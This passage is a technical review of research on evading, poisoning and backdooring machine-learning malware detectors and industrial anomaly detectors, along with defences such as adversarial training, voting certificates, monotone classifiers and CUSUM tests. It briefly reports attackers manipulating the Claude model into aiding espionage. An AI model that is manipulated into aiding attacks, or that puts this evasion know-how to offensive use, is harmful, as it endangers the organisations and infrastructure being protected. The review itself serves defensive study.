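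An attacker also needs more than knowledge of the model. Park and Yener recommend that researchers state whether the attacker has the malware's source code, because some changes are easy to make in source code but difficult in a compiled program. They also recommend stating limits on the attacker's time and computing power, and suggest varying how often the attacker may query the model. An attack that needs thousands of queries may work against a copy of an antivirus product on the attacker's own computer but attract attention if each query goes to the vendor's server.

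### Two experiments by He and colleagues

The survey by He and colleagues includes two new experiments, both on Android apps, which they chose because the data are plentiful. Neither experiment involves industrial software.

The first study examined whether poisoning a malware detector makes later evasion easier. Earlier researchers had found that the two attacks reinforce each other on images. The study used a backdoor, a form of poisoning that teaches the detector to accept files as harmless if they contain a chosen combination of features, called the trigger. Its method, JP, aims the backdoor at one malware family so that it helps only the attacker's own malware.

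They took 149,534 apps from January 2015 to October 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and selected seven malware families as targets. For each family, they poisoned 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training data, and compared the resulting neural network with a clean one. They chose 100 malicious apps that both models detected and tried to disguise them with AdvDroidZero, an evasion attack that needs no knowledge of the model, with a limit of ten queries.

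They repeated this with three kinds of trigger. One could use any feature. Another could use only features that an attacker can change in a working app. The last could use only features that an attacker can't change that way, so the backdoor existed in the model but no real app could open it. Counting the families in their results gives this picture:

| Features allowed in the trigger | Poisoned model easier to evade | No difference | Poisoned model harder to evade |
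|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5 families | 0 | 2 families |
| Changeable in a working app | 4 families | 1 family | 2 families |
| Not changeable in a working app | 3 families | 1 family | 3 families |

He et al. conclude that poisoning doesn't necessarily make a malware detector easier to evade. They attribute this difference from image classifiers to the constraints on working software. A pixel can take almost any value, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so an evasion attack may never find the exact combination that forms the trigger.

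The conclusion is sound as far as it goes, but most of the differences are too small to interpret. The clean models let through between 20% and 36% of the altered apps. With 100 apps per model and a success rate near 30%, chance alone produces a standard error in the difference between two models of about

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.065

A difference would therefore have to exceed about 13 percentage points to stand out clearly. Only four of the 21 differences do, two in each direction. This rough calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models received the same 100 apps, so an app-by-app comparison might detect smaller effects.

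He and colleagues also suggest that defenders could make their own models more robust by deliberately poisoning them with a trigger that no real app can contain. The evidence for this is weaker. It rests on three families, where evasion fell by 6, 7 and 11 points, all within the margin. For another family, the same treatment raised the evasion rate from 20% to 41%.

In a more informative follow-up test, He and colleagues took the triggers that could use any feature and cut them down to the changes that a working app allows. The backdoor almost completely stopped working for two of the seven families. For the other five, it worked on between 11% and 44% of samples, down from at least 84% with the full triggers. This supports Park and Yener's decision to count only attacks that produce real programs, since success in the feature space greatly overstated what these attackers could do.

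In this experiment, He and colleagues divided their files at random into training and test sets, as the developers of JP had done. This is a flaw that they criticise as common in other research on backdoors. In practice, a detector is trained on older files and classifies newer ones, and they suspect that the passage of time may change how well backdoors work.

They avoided this in the second experiment by dividing the apps by date. That experiment was about concept drift, a change in the data over time that makes a trained model less accurate. A drift detector looks for files that don't fit what the model has learned, so that people can examine them or retrain the model. Disguised malware may also fit poorly, so He and colleagues tested whether a drift detector could catch it.

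They attacked two malware detectors, Drebin and APIGraph, each of which caught about 91% of malware before the attack. For each one they selected 1,000 malicious apps that it had recognised and tried to disguise them. The number that then escaped detection rose with the number of queries allowed:

| Detector | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 502 | 586 | 600 |
| APIGraph | 392 | 503 | 551 |

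He and colleagues then gave the successful files to TRANSCENDENT, a drift detector that Lorenzo Cavallaro, who co-wrote the survey, helped develop. It calculates two scores for each verdict. Credibility is roughly how well the file fits the class the model chose, and confidence is roughly how poorly it fits the other class. TRANSCENDENT normally rejects a file if either score is low. He and colleagues changed the rule so that both had to be low. The best of three versions caught nearly 100% of the disguised apps.

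That result would be impressive if few ordinary files triggered the same alarm, but He and colleagues report no false positive rate for it. Their cut-offs, which they set at quartiles of the scores of correctly classified files, suggest the rate could be high. With both cut-offs at the upper quartile, 75% of those files fall below each one, so at least half fall below both, and the drift detector would flag them. With both at the lower quartile, it would flag between zero and 25%. Even 12.5%, the middle of that range, would be far too high for a plant that scans hundreds of files a week.

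He et al. recognise that false positives are critical in practice. They expect most to come from files that really have drifted, and advise using the method in the first days after deployment, when there are few such files. That would limit its use on an engineering workstation that goes years between major updates.

### Infrastructure as subject and as motive

Aryal and colleagues state that critical infrastructure already uses machine learning to detect malware, and they cite the Colonial Pipeline attack to show why better defences are necessary. However, none of their five categories is industrial. They discuss the pipeline alongside ransomware attacks on MediaMarkt, a retailer, and Acer, a computer maker, and they don't show that an attacker evaded a machine learning detector in any of the three cases. NIST knew of no evidence that the ransomware had directly affected the pipeline's OT.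 The case is a good reason to protect office computers, because it shows how much damage an attack on them can do, but it isn't evidence of how accurate malware detectors are on a plant's control-room machines.

Park and Yener, and He and colleagues, make fewer claims about infrastructure. They present malware as a threat to computer users in general and test their arguments on Windows and Android software, so readers are less likely to think the findings are about industrial plants.

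Kim and colleagues study attacks on the models used in industrial control systems, but one of their motivating cases is not industrial. They describe an incident that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers manipulated its language model Claude into helping with espionage against about 30 organisations. The attackers misused a general-purpose model as a tool, which is not an example of poisoning, evasion or extraction in a control system.

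Wang and colleagues use two industrial incidents, Stuxnet and the Maroochy sewage spill, to support their assumptions about insiders. The cases show that people with access or inside knowledge can manipulate a process, and Stuxnet also replayed recordings of normal operation to the monitoring systems. But Wang and colleagues don't claim that either attacker fooled a machine learning model, so the cases can't show how often that happens or how difficult it is.

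They also include research on intrusion detectors trained on ordinary network traffic, because there are few studies and datasets on specialised industrial protocols. They argue that attacks such as flooding a device with messages look much the same on ordinary and industrial networks, so findings from one can apply to the other. This seems reasonable for the traffic between the water plant's historian and its business network. It is less certain for commands to a PLC, where a single message in the correct format can open a valve without changing the volume of traffic.

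### How researchers choose the studies

Each survey's account of the field depends partly on its rules for selecting papers. The survey by He and colleagues covers papers published from 2019 to 2024 in six leading security conferences and journals, and older work found through their reference lists. This method favours research that specialists already consider important. Reports from plant operators or engineering journals would be included only if one of those papers cited them.

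Aryal and colleagues searched several digital libraries and got the most results from the keywords "Adversarial Malware" and "Adversarial attacks in malware". They kept papers with good impact and relevance but don't define either criterion, so another team couldn't repeat the selection exactly. Wang and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, but read only the first five pages of results for each search on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. They found that later pages held more and more irrelevant papers. They also removed papers that overlapped with others or offered little novelty. That makes sense in a guide to techniques, but it tends to remove replications, which repeat an experiment to check its result.

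Kim and colleagues were more systematic in other respects. Four reviewers assessed each study independently, and they report their search terms and the date of the search, 1 December 2025. But they included only peer-reviewed, open-access papers in English. They justify the ten-year window by how quickly the field changes, but give no reason for the open-access rule.

The open-access rule could distort Kim and colleagues' results because the publishers they searched differ in how many papers they make free to read. MDPI makes all its papers free, whereas IEEE and Elsevier keep many of theirs behind a subscription, so MDPI's share of the 101 studies is probably larger than its share of the field. If researchers who work on control logic publish more often in subscription journals, the control layer will seem less studied than it is. Kim and colleagues applied the rule while searching, so their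 selection diagram shows zero papers removed for breaking it, and readers can't estimate how many it excluded. They acknowledge that different search conditions could change both the categories and the number of studies.

Search terms also affect which papers a survey covers. Kim and colleagues required a phrase such as "industrial control systems" or "industrial internet of things". Wang and colleagues also searched for terms such as "smart grid", "SCADA" and "automotive". Kim and colleagues would have found a paper on attacks against electricity forecasting that used only the term "smart grid" only if it cited, or was cited by, another paper in their collection.

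Neither team used "malware" as a search term, and the malware surveys don't treat industrial computers as a category. Both groups of surveys could therefore easily miss research on malware detectors for engineering workstations and historians, the computers where the water plant would be most likely to run one.

### False alarms as a security failure

Only He and colleagues explicitly list false alarms as a security failure, which they classify under availability. Wang and colleagues' definition of availability violations could also cover false alarms, because it includes attacks that sabotage a model until it can't do its job. Aryal and colleagues and Park and Yener concentrate on malicious files that pass as harmless.

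The omission matters because an attacker may want to cause false alarms rather than hide malware. Suppose someone poisons the training data so that a detector flags the water plant's own PLC programming software. The engineers would lose a tool they need in an emergency, or they would switch the detector off, which would let in any malware that followed. A researcher who measured only evasion would miss this attack.

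He et al. define the failure well but find little research on it. Of the 59 works they survey, only four concern the availability of the verdicts: a poisoning attack from 2014 and three drift detectors. They note that malware detectors have changed a great deal since 2014 and call for newer research on attacks of that kind.

They are less convincing on drift, which they connect mainly with false alarms and so with availability. Drift also causes detectors to miss malware, so it belongs under integrity as well. In a study they cite, Chen, Ding and Wagner updated an Android detector on data from more than seven years. The updates cut the share of missed malware from 14% to 9%, and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

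Availability also has a narrower meaning in the grid than in a plant. For He and colleagues, it means that people can use the detector's verdicts, whereas for a plant operator it means that water reaches the town. Either can fail without the other. A detector that raises 50 false alarms a day may be useless while the pumps run normally, and a single false alarm may interrupt the supply if it leads to the wrong file being quarantined.

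### Physical harm

Aryal and colleagues criticise how researchers measure attacks, citing unlimited access to the target model, favourable datasets and weak classifiers. They say that evasion rates capture only a small part of an attack's quality. Park and Yener similarly say that all 11 attacks in their survey have high reported evasion rates but cannot be compared fairly without a common dataset or detector.

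Aryal and colleagues suggest that researchers measure whether an attack works on other models, how noticeable the alteration is, and how much of the malware's function survives. These measures would describe attacks better, but they do not cover the damage the malware does afterwards. That limit is natural for a survey of file classifiers, because the harm done by the same evasive program could range from minor to disastrous depending on the computer it infects.

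It is harder to justify in the industrial surveys. Kim and colleagues give the danger of physical damage as a reason for studying attacks on industrial AI. The results they set out to collect from each study were accuracy, F1 score and attack success rate, along with other performance figures where available. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

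The example detector from earlier, with 83% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 score of about 0.87. The score is the same whether the ten files it missed were advertising software or programs that could rewrite a PLC. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. An attack that succeeds nine times in ten at hiding a harmless 1 cm change in the tank level scores higher than one that succeeds once in ten at hiding an overflow.

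Wang and colleagues come closest to describing physical harm, in an example about a tank of sulphuric acid with a maximum level of 80 cm. An anomaly detector predicts a reading of 60 cm and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than 5 cm. The attacker changes a reading from 58 cm to 70 cm, then alters a second, related sensor until the gap between the reading and the prediction shrinks to 3 cm. The detector raises no alarm, and Wang and colleagues say that the attacker has achieved an overflow.

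The numbers in the example show a successful evasion but not an overflow. The altered reading is still 10 cm below the maximum, and a reading that is too high would normally lead a controller to stop filling the tank. Whether acid spills depends on the true level, the rate of inflow and the controller's response, none of which the example gives.

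## Why do malware detectors miss altered malware, and which defences hold?

Malware authors who disguise a program must keep it working, so they have less freedom than someone who alters a photograph to fool an image classifier. An altered file that gets past the detector but no longer runs fails as an attack, just as an altered sensor reading does if it causes no overflow. Even so, detectors miss altered malware. Many of them add up the evidence in a file, so harmless-looking content can outweigh the remaining malicious content.

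Researchers have tried to remove this weakness by training detectors on altered malware, by classifying parts of a file separately and combining the results by vote, and by building detectors whose score cannot fall when someone adds content. Only the last two approaches come with a proof, and each proof covers only certain changes to a file.

### An altered file must still run

Park and Yener point out that bytes and pixels are both numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker can calculate changes to either in the same way. However, changing a pixel from 120 to 123 barely alters the picture, while changing one byte among a program's instructions can stop the program from running. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the total size of the change so that people won't notice it. That limit means little for software, because adding thousands of bytes may do no harm even though changing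 one can break the program.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally describe how altering software to evade a classifier differs from altering an image. A function φ turns a program or image *z* into a list of features, *x* = φ(*z*). For images, φ is usually differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel to move the features in a chosen direction. For most software, φ is neither differentiable nor invertible, so no formula converts a desired list of features back into working code. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

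An attacker therefore has to modify the program itself and see how the features change. Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on such modifications. The table compares a typical attack on an image classifier with their attack on Drebin, an Android malware detector.

| Constraint | Image | Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Change any pixel, within 0 to 255 | Add code but remove none |
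| Preserved semantics | The picture still shows the same thing | The malicious behaviour stays the same |
| Plausibility | People can't see the change | The app resembles a real one, and it installs and starts |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | The change survives tools that strip out unused code |

Two of these, preserved behaviour and plausibility, are hard to check. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count behaviour as preserved if the altered program passes a chosen set of tests. A person often has to judge plausibility. The preprocessing condition is easier to express. If *A* is a cleaning step the defender applies and *T*(*z*) is the altered program, the attacker needs *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*), meaning that cleaning leaves the program unchanged.

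The constraints also produce changes that the attacker didn't plan. The invented ransomware from earlier scored 5, with 2 points for encrypting many files and 3 for deleting old copies, and the alarm threshold was 2. In the feature space, an attacker could switch on "carries a known vendor's signature", which has a weight of −4, and lower the score to 1. In the problem space, they would need the vendor's signing key. They could instead add code for printing reports, a feature that in this example also has a weight of −4, but that code needs a supporting library with a weight of 2. The score would then be 5 − 4 + 2 = 3, which still triggers the alarm.

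Pierazzi and colleagues call the library's contribution a side-effect feature. If δ is the intended change in the features and η the side effects, the altered program has the features

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

Side effects can help the attacker or hinder them, and for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Two theorems connect the feature space with real programs. Under the first, an attack on a real program can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the detector. Under the second, an attack must exist if the attacker can also make every permitted feature change in a working program. Images nearly meet this added condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software seldom does. Because of the first theorem, defenders can rule out attacks using any real program that the constraints allow by proving that no permitted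 feature change leads to a benign verdict. They don't need to examine individual programs.

### How well the attack worked

Software's constraints did very little to protect Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious, and used a random two-thirds for training. They attacked Drebin, a linear classifier like the one in the example, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

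The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that either detector had caught, typically within minutes, provided that the code-insertion software ran without an error. The 100% evasion rate excludes the apps on which this software failed. The tests also checked only that the altered apps would install and start. The malicious behaviour should survive because the attack leaves the original code unchanged, but nobody tested every function of every app.

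Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin, was no safer against this attack and was worse at ordinary malware detection. It detected 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while Drebin detected 5,330 (90%). A defence that only makes the attacker change more features is of little use if adding features is easy.

The threat model assumes a strong attacker, who knows the training data, the features and the model's weights, and a detector that uses only static analysis. He et al. therefore correctly list the attack under perfect knowledge, while Park and Yener mislabel it "black box". Park and Yener also class the search as trial and error, whereas Pierazzi et al. call it gradient-driven because the model's weights guide it.

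Park and Yener also divide attacks by what they edit. Six of their 11 attacks edit bytes and metadata, and five transform code. Changing bytes in unused parts of a file is safer for the attacker than changing code, because the program never executes those bytes. For the same reason, a defender may be able to remove them before the file reaches the detector, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that this would defeat one attack on Windows software.

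### Why added content lowers the score

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attribute the success of added content to how detectors combine features. Common neural networks for malware detection begin much like a linear classifier, by computing a weighted sum for each of several hundred internal signals. In a sum, a large enough negative amount can offset any positive one. The ransomware's score falls from 5 to 1 if its author adds two harmless features with weights of −2 each, although the program still encrypts files and deletes the old copies.

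Added benign features can mislead a neural network in two ways. They can cancel a signal that indicates malware, or strengthen a signal that indicates harmless software until it outweighs the rest. When Herzog and colleagues attacked a network called DeepDrebin, the average share of apps in which a malware signal was active fell from 28% to 13%. The problem is older than machine learning for malware. Herzog and colleagues note that Lowd and Meek had shown by 2005 that spammers could get past filters by padding their messages with words from legitimate email.

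### Training on altered malware

The most direct remedy is to show the detector altered malware during training, with the correct label. Researchers call this adversarial training. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to make its average error on the training files as small as possible. Adversarial training first lets an imaginary attacker make each file as hard as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

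Here *y* is the correct label, *f* is the detector's verdict, *L* is the size of its error, and *S*(*x*) is the set of changes that leave file *x* working. The inner maximum corresponds to the attacker's best change against the current detector, and the outer minimum to the detector that does best against such changes. If the attacker and the defender measure success differently, mathematicians call the problem bilevel.

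Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for software, because *S*(*x*) is an enormous set of program variants with no smooth path between them. In practice, an attack program searches for variants that evade the detector, and the developers train on what it finds. The retrained detector resists those variants and perhaps similar ones. Retraining also changes the detector, so the best attack on the old version may no longer be the best attack on the new one.

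*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on three families of Windows malware. Each family had its own detector, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each experiment used 250 malicious and 250 benign samples. The attacker had full access to the current detector and used one program that learned by trial and error which edits worked. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded detection.

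| Family | Ordinary training | One round of adversarial training | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of adversarial training was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat. This is good evidence against judging the training by whether a detector resists an earlier attack. Repeated rounds, with a new attack on each new detector, worked much better for Strab and DCRat.

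Jurečková and colleagues call the outcome "near-total immunity", which is too strong. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of 48, 53 and 50 malicious files, so the 1.9% for the Strab detector is a single file. They also report that the average number of queries per successful evasion of Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure comes from that same file. No successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%.

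The results of successive rounds give another reason for caution. The attack program found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evasive files against successive Strab detectors. A team that stopped after the third round would have thought the defence nearly complete, but the program found another 99 files in the next round. When the program finds nothing, developers learn only that this program can no longer evade the detector. Jurečková and colleagues used the same program for training and for the final test, so they didn't test the detectors against a different one. They also chose the three malware families because the program worked well on them.

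The false positive rate is just as uncertain. The final detectors wrongly flagged at most one of about 50 benign files per family. One error in 50 files is a rate of 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% ceiling that Huynh and colleagues set, so the test is too small to show whether a detector meets that ceiling.

Herzog and colleagues obtained less encouraging results on a much larger set, 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, then each month added the correct labels of 400 apps, in most cases those the detector was least certain about. An attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious app, and the altered versions went into the retraining pool. Over the last 30 months, this reduced the evasion rate of DRMD, the best existing detector in their comparison, from 100% to 26%. Drebin's rate stayed at 100%. Monthly updates with a few hundred labels are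 a weaker defence than the repeated rounds of Jurečková and colleagues, but they are closer to what a vendor with few analysts could do.

### Voting over parts of a file

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the verdict. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from image recognition. The method divides a file into equal parts that don't overlap, padding the last one if necessary. A classifier judges each part separately, and the majority judgement becomes the verdict on the file. Related methods classify random samples of a file's content, but this one can classify every part, so the vote count is exact.

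Suppose that a file from the water plant's contractor has 100 parts, of which 70 receive a malicious vote and 30 a benign one. An attacker who alters *k* parts can at worst turn *k* malicious votes into benign ones. The malicious verdict is safe as long as

70 − *k* > 30 + *k*

which means that *k* must be less than 20. With 19 altered parts, the vote is still 51 to 49. With 20 it could be a tie, and the proof no longer applies, though the attack may still fail.

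The number of parts changed matters more than the number of bytes. If each part holds 10 kilobytes, the attacker could rewrite 19 whole parts, or 190 kilobytes, without affecting the verdict. But changing one byte in each of 20 parts would exceed the guarantee.

The argument holds only if the other 81 parts stay exactly as they were, and an insertion can change them. One extra byte at the beginning of the file shifts every later byte by one place, so the contents of all 100 parts change and the old votes no longer apply. The certificate for insertions therefore assumes that they leave the existing parts unchanged, for example because the new content fills whole new parts. In that case the 70 malicious votes stand, and the attacker can only add benign votes to the existing 30. Adding up to 39 parts leaves the verdict unchanged, since the vote is then at worst 70 to 69. An attacker who is free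 to make the file larger can add more than 39.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses a different measure, edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two files. It deletes random pieces of the file before classification, so it doesn't depend on fixed boundaries between parts. Researchers are still working on guarantees of this kind. For instance, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares an ordinary classifier with a smoothed one on clean data and with artificial noise.

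A certified verdict can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the verdict is stable. If malicious code occupies only ten of the 100 parts, the vote may be 90 to 10 for benign before anyone has tried to disguise the file. The same calculation then certifies that wrong verdict as stable. Voting is particularly vulnerable to this error because most of an infected program may be ordinary code.

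### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier goes further against one kind of change. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *A* is any set of added features, its score *f* satisfies

*f*(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

Adding content to a program can raise the detector's score but never lower it. Malware that reaches the alarm threshold will therefore still reach it after any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Since no added feature can help the attacker, the first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that no working program made by adding features can evade detection.

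The simplest way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights. In the ransomware example, the weight of the vendor's signature would change from −4 to 0, so nothing the attacker adds could lower the ransomware's score of 5. But the vendor's backup tool also encrypts files and deletes old copies, and without credit for its signature, its score would rise from 1 to 5. No threshold could then separate the two programs, so the plant would have to either miss the ransomware or accept a false alarm on its backup software.

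Monotonic detectors generally have this drawback because nothing in a file can count as evidence that it is safe. The water plant could reduce the problem by checking files against a list of approved ones before the model runs. This is easier for a plant with a few dozen stable programs than for an office where people install new ones every week.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detectors with a new design, MalSets. It converts the text of each feature into numbers, and a small network computes 200 signals from them. For each signal, the detector keeps only the highest value among all the features in the app, so an added feature can raise this value but can't lower it. The last stage adds up the signals using weights that are never negative. The network that processes individual features can use negative weights, so it is freer to learn than in earlier monotone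 designs.

MalSets was compared with other detectors on the same Android apps over the last 30 months of the dataset. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app, and they ranged from one who knew nothing about the features to one with full knowledge. F1 scores are out of 100. The last column gives the scores when the attacker alters all malware and the altered versions enter the monthly retraining. It shows two figures where the result depended on how far the attacker pushed the detector's score.

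| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion with full knowledge | F1 under attack, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 or 34.1 |
| MalSets design without the monotone last stage | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 or 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |

The 0% follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the design. That figure covers only malware that the detector had already caught. The detector missed plenty more, and its F1 score of 38.4 is too low for any plant to rely on it alone. A detector would get that score if, for example, it caught 38% of the malware and 38% of its alarms were correct.

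Monotonicity lowered MalSets' F1 score by 9.7 points, about a fifth of the score without it. The scores don't separate false alarms from missed malware, but Herzog and colleagues explain how the two are linked. If all the features of a malicious app also occur in some benign app, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this was true of 32% of the malware. When the detector could use every feature in an app, including those that first appeared after training, the share fell to 3%.

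Whether the monotone stage is worthwhile depends on how often attackers adapt to the detector. In months without attacks, the version without this stage is 9.7 points better. In months when attackers alter all malware with full knowledge of the detector, it is between 1.7 and 8.1 points worse. MalSets, which includes the stage, therefore has the better monthly average only if such attacks occur in more than about 55% of months, assuming the 8.1-point gap, or 85%, assuming the 1.7-point gap. These thresholds are rough because they treat every missed file as equally serious. A plant that expects one determined attacker might prefer the guarantee even if the average is lower.

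Most earlier designs lost more detection performance. In the same comparison, restricting DeepDrebin to non-negative weights reduced its F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1. Herzog and colleagues cite work by Incer and others in which monotone decision trees lost about 13% of their detection rate on Windows programs.

The guarantee covers only attacks that add features. An attacker can still lower the score by removing or hiding a malicious feature without breaking the program, or poison the training data so that the detector learns the wrong weights. Android also suits the method unusually well, because Drebin's features form a simple list of items that are present or absent. The water plant's engineering workstation would most likely run Windows, where such lists are only part of what detectors examine, and where attackers also delete content or compress a program so that its code stays hidden until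 it runs.

### Which attacker each result covers

The results for the three defences and for the attack on Drebin can't be ranked because the tests allowed the attacker to do different things.

| Result | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, attack on Drebin | Everything about the detector | Android apps, by adding code | Detectors that run the app |
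| Jurečková and colleagues, repeated training | Full access to each new detector | Windows files, with one attack program | Other attack programs and malware families |
| Gibert and colleagues, voting | Any amount | A limited number of parts of a file | Wider changes, and insertions that shift other parts |
| Herzog and colleagues, MalSets | From almost nothing to everything | Android apps, by adding any number of features | Removed or hidden features, and poisoning |

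Malware authors routinely compress their programs, a technique called packing that neither proof covers. Packing changes nearly every part of the file and hides many of the features that a monotone classifier relies on. A defender usually has to run a packed program to see what it does, which is one reason commercial products combine several kinds of detector.

### Several detectors in a row

Vendors rarely disclose how the parts of their detectors fit together, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built their own detector from published parts. It first checks a file against a set of signatures and a list of approved files. If neither check is conclusive, a static model examines the file. If the result is still uncertain, a dynamic model classifies the file using a record of its behaviour in an emulator, a program that imitates a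 Windows computer.

Ponte and colleagues built 37 versions that differed in how many files each level passed on and in the data that they used to train it. They trained them on up to 100,212 files and tested them on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign ones, with thresholds that gave a false positive rate of about 1%. For the attacks they altered 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, by adding content that doesn't affect how the program runs. They considered four attackers:

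- one who knows nothing about the system and practises on a substitute model
- one who knows the signatures
- one who has a copy of the static model
- one who has both the signatures and the static model.

Signatures, the oldest technology in the system, stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker didn't know them, whether or not the attacker had the static model. When the attacker knew them, the share fell to about 25%. Many products store their signatures on the customer's computer, so a plant shouldn't count on keeping them secret. The signature level classified only about 13% of the ordinary test files. It may have succeeded against altered files because the added content, which came from other programs, can itself match a signature.

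The versions differed most in how they treated files that the static model classified as harmless. The standard version sends all of them to the emulator. Faster versions accept a file immediately if the static model estimates the probability of malware to be below a cut-off. With the highest cut-off, about 3.7%, and smaller training sets, one version caught about 96% of unaltered malware and took the least time to train. But an attacker who could push a file below the cut-off could avoid the dynamic model. That model was also trained on only 3,373 behaviour records, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped virtually none of the attacks that got past the first two levels.

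The standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. It took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, which is too slow for a busy mail server. A plant that scans 300 files from a contractor once a week would wait 20 minutes, which is acceptable. The 1% false positive rate is harder to accept, since it would mean three false alarms a week.

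These figures probably make all 37 versions look stronger than they are. Ponte and colleagues aimed their attacks only at the signatures and the static model, then tried the results on the whole system, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. An attacker who could optimise against the complete system would do at least as well. The researchers also didn't test packed files separately, although their data include some, or try to disguise what malware does while it runs.

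Even a failed attack can slow the defender's scans. Altered files are larger, which slows the static model, and those that get past the first two levels need the emulator, which took about eight seconds per file on the researchers' equipment. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could use these delays to overload a system on purpose. If all 300 of the contractor's files needed emulation, the scan would take 40 minutes instead of 20, and engineers waiting for an urgent controller update might skip the scan.

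## What changes when the attack must pass through a physical process?

Like malware authors, attackers who falsify readings at a water plant work under constraints. To stay hidden, they must send readings that agree with one another and with the physics of the process. For example, when the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the tank level has to rise. Anomaly detectors can check relations like this one.

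In published experiments, attackers who controlled a few well-chosen sensors often avoided detection. Physics still limits how quickly they can do damage without raising an alarm, and engineers can estimate that limit.

### From a prediction to an alarm

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, divide detection into two steps. A model predicts the next reading, and a statistical test then judges the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the residual. Engineers can derive the model from physical equations or fit it to recorded data. For a tank, the equation follows from the conservation of mass:

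predicted level = last level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the base

Suppose the water plant's tank has a base of 100 square metres, an inflow of 50 litres per second and an outflow of 30. It gains 1.2 cubic metres a minute, so the level should rise by 1.2 cm a minute. If the last reading was 60.0 cm, the model predicts 61.2 cm a minute later. If the sensor then reports 61.5 cm, the residual is 0.3 cm.

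The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. Urbina and colleagues call it stateless because it ignores earlier readings. A stateful test accumulates evidence over time, and a common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *d*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual at reading *k*, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *d* is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so ordinary noise doesn't make *S* grow for long. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a quiet period from offsetting a later attack. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero.

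In the following run, *d* is 0.5 cm and the alarm threshold is 2 cm. From the fourth minute, an attacker makes the level sensor report a rise of 0.2 cm a minute instead of the true 1.2 cm.

| Minute | Size of residual (cm) | *S* (cm) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
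| 8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Yes |

A stateless test with a threshold of 1.5 cm would miss this attack however long it lasted. Urbina and colleagues saw the same difference on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research, where a pump adds acid to control the pH. They set the stateless and CUSUM tests to a false alarm probability of 1%. Both tests raised an alarm when they falsified the pH readings, but only the CUSUM test did when they made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. Yet most of the earlier papers they reviewed used stateless tests.

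Detectors based on neural networks work in much the same way. Some predict the next value of every sensor from its recent past. Others, called autoencoders, reproduce a set of readings, and the reconstruction error serves as the residual. An autoencoder trained only on normal data reproduces normal combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. It needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant, and nobody has to write down the equations. However, some of the regularities it learns from the training data may not be physical laws.

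### Errors that leave no residual

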